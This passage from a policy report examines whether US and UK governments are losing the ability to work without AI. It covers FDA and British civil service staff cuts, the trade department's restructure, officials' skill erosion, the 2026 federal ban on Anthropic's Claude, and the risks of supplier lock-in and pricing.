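The agency's head, Marty Makary, defended the cuts on other grounds. He said that the agency had to remove redundancies and that the cuts returned it to its staffing level before Covid, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in medical regulation. He promoted AI separately, saying in an FDA announcement of its plan to use AI in every part of the agency that the technology could reduce some tasks from days to minutes. The FDA's former technology chief welcomed much of the upheaval but told BioSpace (*‘Chaotic’ HHS Overhaul a Wrecking Ball Toward a Better FDA*) that he didn't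 believe AI would replace people.

AI probably didn't cause these cuts, but it could make them permanent. If it helps the remaining reviewers keep up with new applications, the agency will struggle to justify hiring more. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". The 20 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how much reviewing capacity the agency lost, because it doesn't show how many of the people who left had reviewed applications.

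British ministers linked AI to savings more openly. In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said a 15 per cent savings target was "more than possible because of advances in technology and AI", as Computing's *AI and technology tasked with cutting civil service costs by 15%* reports. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, expected the number of civil servants to fall as departments adopted AI. That summer, departments agreed to cut their administration budgets by 16 per cent by 2029–30. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated that this could cut 40,000 jobs, according to *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* (Markson, 2026). The National Audit Office expects at least 8,500 people, about a fifth of that estimate, to leave under exit schemes planned up to 2027.

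Promises like these can lead to staff cuts even if the software is late or works poorly, because the budget falls on a fixed date. A parliamentary committee asked the Cabinet Office in March 2026 how it had allowed for the costs of licences, maintenance, security and training, according to a letter published by UK Parliament.

The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, by contrast, doesn't expect AI to reduce its staff numbers. Its head, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that he expected it to be "broadly the same size in 2030", as Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC perm sec says AI adoption won’t reduce staff numbers*. It had nearly 67,000 full-time-equivalent staff and had added just over 2,000 that financial year, mostly to check that people pay the right tax and to collect debts. It also has to cut its administration costs by 17 per cent, so it plans to shrink its core operations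 and retrain some of the people who work there.

### The trade department's restructure

The Department for Business and Trade, which helps British companies export, found no evidence in its own trial of Copilot that the tool made staff more productive. In 2025 it still planned to cut 900 jobs in Britain and 600 overseas, reducing its staff from 8,000 to 6,500, according to PCS, a civil service union.

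The trade minister Chris Bryant denied that AI was taking over these jobs, telling parliament in November 2025 that "we are not replacing staff with AI and digital technology" (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2025). In another answer that day, also on Parallel Parliament, he said some markets would have fewer export staff because the department wanted to concentrate on those with the best prospects for growth. In a February 2026 answer, the department forecast that its staff working on trade within Britain would fall from 1,396 to 1,140 by March 2029 (Beyond the Vote, *Written questions by Baldwin*). It planned to manage the reduction through "rigorous prioritisation", which presumably means some work will stop.

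The unions suspected that the department was relying on AI more than it admitted. PCS accused it of "gambling on AI" and asked how software would introduce companies to foreign buyers or get them into trade shows. The team that helps small firms to export faced a 40 per cent cut. Two other unions, Prospect and the FDA (which represents senior officials), had written to the department in September 2025 to complain that it had not answered requests for the reasons behind the cuts (Bectu, 2025). In July 2026 the FDA criticised the "AI-enabled" restructure as change by stealth in *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, 2026).

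The timing partly supports the minister. The department had planned the cuts by September 2025, but its Export Support Chatbot was still in an invitation-only trial in late November, according to *Launching the Export Support Chatbot* (Hellstrom, 2025), so the trial's results can't have determined how many people should go. The chatbot used official and partner sources to answer questions about exporting, with citations. It also offered to connect people with complicated questions to an export adviser. This supports the unions' argument, because the chatbot needs advisers to handle those questions. The department employed 140 international trade advisers in January 2026 but couldn't say how many it would have in September 2026, according to *Trade Promotion* (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

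The department's other AI tools help staff find information, which may save time, but they cannot phone overseas buyers. *Introducing Ask DBT* (Revell, 2026) describes one that searches the department's intranet. Another lets investment advisers search records of the department's contacts with companies, according to Digital Watch's *UK's DBT connects DBT Assist AI tool to live government data*.

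Suppose a team of 100 advisers spends 30 per cent of its time on questions that a chatbot could answer, and then loses 40 people. The chatbot takes over the work of 30, which leaves 60 advisers to do the work of 70, so the work of ten goes undone. The department can't tell from staff numbers alone how much of the lost advisers' work the chatbot has taken over, because those numbers would fall by 40 even if the chatbot answered nothing. It would need to count the firms it helped before and after the cuts, and record what help each one got.

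Comparing total staff numbers will be even less useful, because in July 2026 the government merged the department with parts of the science and technology department. *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers*, a note from HW Chamber, a local chamber of commerce, describes the restructure as a move towards "digital and AI-enabled services", which is closer to the unions' account than to the minister's.

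On this evidence, budgets and new priorities explain the cuts better than AI does. The case is also less relevant to delegation than the American regulator's, because most export advice isn't an administrative decision. But it shows how a department can lose people it would need later without deciding to replace them with software. If the department wanted its advisers back, it would have to find people who know foreign markets and rebuild their contacts, which would be equally hard whether or not it had built a chatbot.

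### Practice with AI and practice without it

Keeping staff doesn't guarantee that they can still do the work unaided. The tax authority has tested software that summarises a phone call while an official is taking it and suggests what to do next. The summaries mostly save typing, but the suggestions replace some of the official's judgement. After three years, an official who always accepts the suggestions may have forgotten how to choose the next step herself, though she might also have learned from seeing thousands of good ones.

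The tax authority could find out which has happened by hiding the suggestion on one call in twenty, chosen at random. An official who takes 40 calls a day would handle two without help. If she chose correctly on 90 per cent of those calls in the first year and 75 per cent in the third, she would probably have lost some skill, unless the calls had become harder. Huang and Vishnoi propose this kind of test.

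Governments have been training people to use AI, which is a different skill from doing the work without it. The British trade department provided specialist AI training alongside the launch of its intranet tool, according to *Whitehall's AI playbook* (Ingham, 2026). In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American defence official described refusing to see any work that the team hasn't run through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. That rule need not weaken older skills, because someone could write a report alone and use AI only to check it. But if AI writes every first draft, nobody on the team practises writing one.

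Experiments on other professions can help show whether using AI erodes officials' skills, but only if they measure skill loss over time. In an experiment by Qazi and colleagues, doctors made less accurate diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. The experiment measured how well they resisted bad advice on the day, not whether months of good advice had made them worse at working alone. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of use, and compare them with colleagues who never had it.

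Even a clear decline among doctors wouldn't show how quickly officials lose skill. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient recovers or a later test contradicts it. An official who wrongly ends a grant may never hear about it, so she has fewer chances to notice her judgement getting worse. Offices also replace staff, and a recruit who has only ever worked with AI has no old skill to lose. A test that follows individuals could therefore find no decline even if the office as a whole lost the ability to do the work.

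The tax authority's recruitment suggests how slowly an office rebuilds skill. It set up an academy to train new compliance staff and was ahead of schedule, but Marks admitted that it was only just filling its vacancies. Hiring for about 1,000 further posts would take another two years to reach full speed. He also recalled the work and pensions department's effort to recruit 13,500 work coaches about five years earlier. Both were expanding rather than taking work back from AI, but an office that had let its readers go would face the same job market and the same training.

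### The order to stop using Claude

Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology tested how dependent agencies were on a single supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as defence had six months to comply. Because the order had nothing to do with how well Claude worked in civilian offices, it is close to a natural experiment.

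FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* checked the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The number using Anthropic's models was almost certainly higher, because agencies don't always name the model behind a tool.

| Agency | What it used Claude for | What happened after the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Treasury** | Coding, by about 100 engineers | The engineers moved to OpenAI's and Google's tools |
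| **State Department** | Summaries, drafts and translation in a chatbot with thousands of users | The chatbot switched to an OpenAI model within days |
| **Health and Human Services** | General use by thousands of employees | The department disabled access and told its divisions to look for alternatives |
| **Office of Personnel Management** | An early trial of summaries, drafting and "decision support" | The office stopped and expected no effect on its work |
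| **NASA** | One pilot chatbot and another in planning | The agency said it would meet the six-month deadline |
| **Defense Department** | Research and intelligence analysis, partly through software from the company Palantir | The department moved the work to other suppliers by early October |

Replacing Claude was easiest where it did general office work. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that migration had "proceeded easily". The State Department's chatbot could already run on more than one model, and it was due to use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by the Monday after the order, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated, so the switch was a step down in quality. Staff at the health department had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, according to a Hill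 article reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2026).

The disruption to civilian agencies lasted four weeks. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, a federal court in California paused the order on 26 March and GSA made Anthropic's models available again. Agencies that had only begun to plan a replacement could stop, so this episode may understate how hard a full exit would have been.

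On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies other than Anthropic for its classified networks, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports. In September Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's Claude. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, more than a month after its own target of the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

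The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published what the change cost. Michael said the change had "been great" and that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT better, but he had an interest in saying so. Another defence official told Vincent that twenty minutes of work with Claude at home produced as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official mainly blamed the military's platform for lacking features such as AI agents, so this comparison isn't evidence that the replacement models were worse.

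Very little of this work seems to have returned to people. The Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon replaced one model with another. The personnel office may be an exception, since it had barely begun to use Claude and its staff could carry on as before. At the health department, some employees presumably went back to writing their own summaries, at least for a while.

Parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic back. In April its chief executive met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss how agencies could use Mythos, its most advanced model (Tech Brew, *Washington just can't quit Anthropic*, 2026). By May agencies were testing Mythos alongside other companies' most advanced cybersecurity models (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). In June parts of the National Security Agency lost access to its successor, Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta,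 *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). An older model may be a poor substitute in cybersecurity, because attackers can use the best model they can get. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure.

### Changing supplier and doing without

An office that can easily change AI suppliers may still be unable to work without AI. The hypothetical grant office could change models in an afternoon, but it would need skilled readers to work without one.

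Having several suppliers can even weaken the case for keeping those people, although it doesn't protect the office from risks that affect every supplier at once. Suppose the office can use any of three models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing all three that year is one in a thousand, so a manager could reasonably decide that paying readers to stand by is a waste of money. If a court then ruled that a person must read every file, or all three models turned out to misjudge the same kind of grant, the office would have no readers to do the work.

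Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model and should use several. Using several models helps protect against losing a supplier, but it doesn't preserve the ability to work without AI. The ban is fairly good evidence that agencies weren't locked in to Anthropic for general office tasks. It provides almost no evidence about whether they could have returned the work to people, because Trump hadn't told them to stop using AI.

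### One dollar a year

Low prices may also have encouraged agencies to start using AI. In 2025 several companies offered their AI to the US government at a heavy discount. Anthropic offered its AI for $1 a year per agency, and the health department accepted. At that price an agency has little reason to ask whether the tool is worth having until the discount ends.

A supplier can charge more at that point if the agency has cut staff in the meantime. Suppose an agency has paid $1 for 10,000 employees to use a model for a year, and the supplier now asks for $200 per person, or $2 million a year. If the agency has kept all its staff, it can refuse and lose only some convenience. But if it has cut 100 posts that cost $120,000 a year each, giving up the model would mean spending $12 million a year to refill them, so it will probably pay the supplier.

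Competition limits the price increase. If a rival charges $150 per person and switching to it costs $300,000, the agency would pay $1.8 million in the first year after switching, or $180 per person. The original supplier can't charge much more than that without losing the contract, even though the agency would pay over six times as much to avoid rehiring. The quick changes at the Treasury and the State Department suggest that switching costs were low for coding and chatbots. Low switching costs would not protect agencies if every supplier raised its prices together.

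### Building tools at home

Some governments have tried to rely less on suppliers by building their own tools. The British government's AI incubator made Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, as well as tools that transcribe meetings and help with planning. Building them in-house gives officials control over the instructions, the tests and the screens that staff see, but not necessarily over the model. Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. If OpenAI withdrew that model, the team would have to connect another and test the results again, but that would be much easier than replacing a product whose workings only the vendor understood.

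Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a government can run one on its own computers, and the developer can't switch it off or raise its price. But the government has to pay for the computers and for people who can maintain and secure the system. Britain wants to raise the share of civil servants who are digital specialists from 5.5 per cent in April 2025 to 10 per cent, which would make running such a model more practical.

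Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI* cites about 1,500 British public contracts for AI, reportedly worth £3.35 billion. The digital rights campaign group warns that departments risk becoming locked in to large American companies and recommends cheaper open-source alternatives. The warning is plausible for products integrated with an agency's records, as Claude was at the Pentagon. But the contract total doesn't show how many agencies could leave their suppliers at short notice, and the civilian agencies' experience with Claude suggests that some could.

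Neither approach helps an office whose staff no longer know how to judge a file. A manual fallback does, but it is expensive because the office has to pay people for work that software could do for less. A partial fallback, such as having staff read a random batch of files without AI every quarter, costs less. The few people it keeps in practice couldn't take over the whole job at once, but they could train those who would. When the health department told its divisions to plan for working without Claude, it asked them to find out which tasks depended on the model and what could replace it. A useful next step would be to list which of those tasks employees could still do themselves.

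These cases are relevant mainly to the capacity and reversal tests. The staff cuts are evidence of lost capacity, but not of a ratchet, because budgets and politics explain them better than earlier delegation does. The break with Anthropic is evidence against lock-in to one supplier, but it does not show how hard it would be to return work to people.
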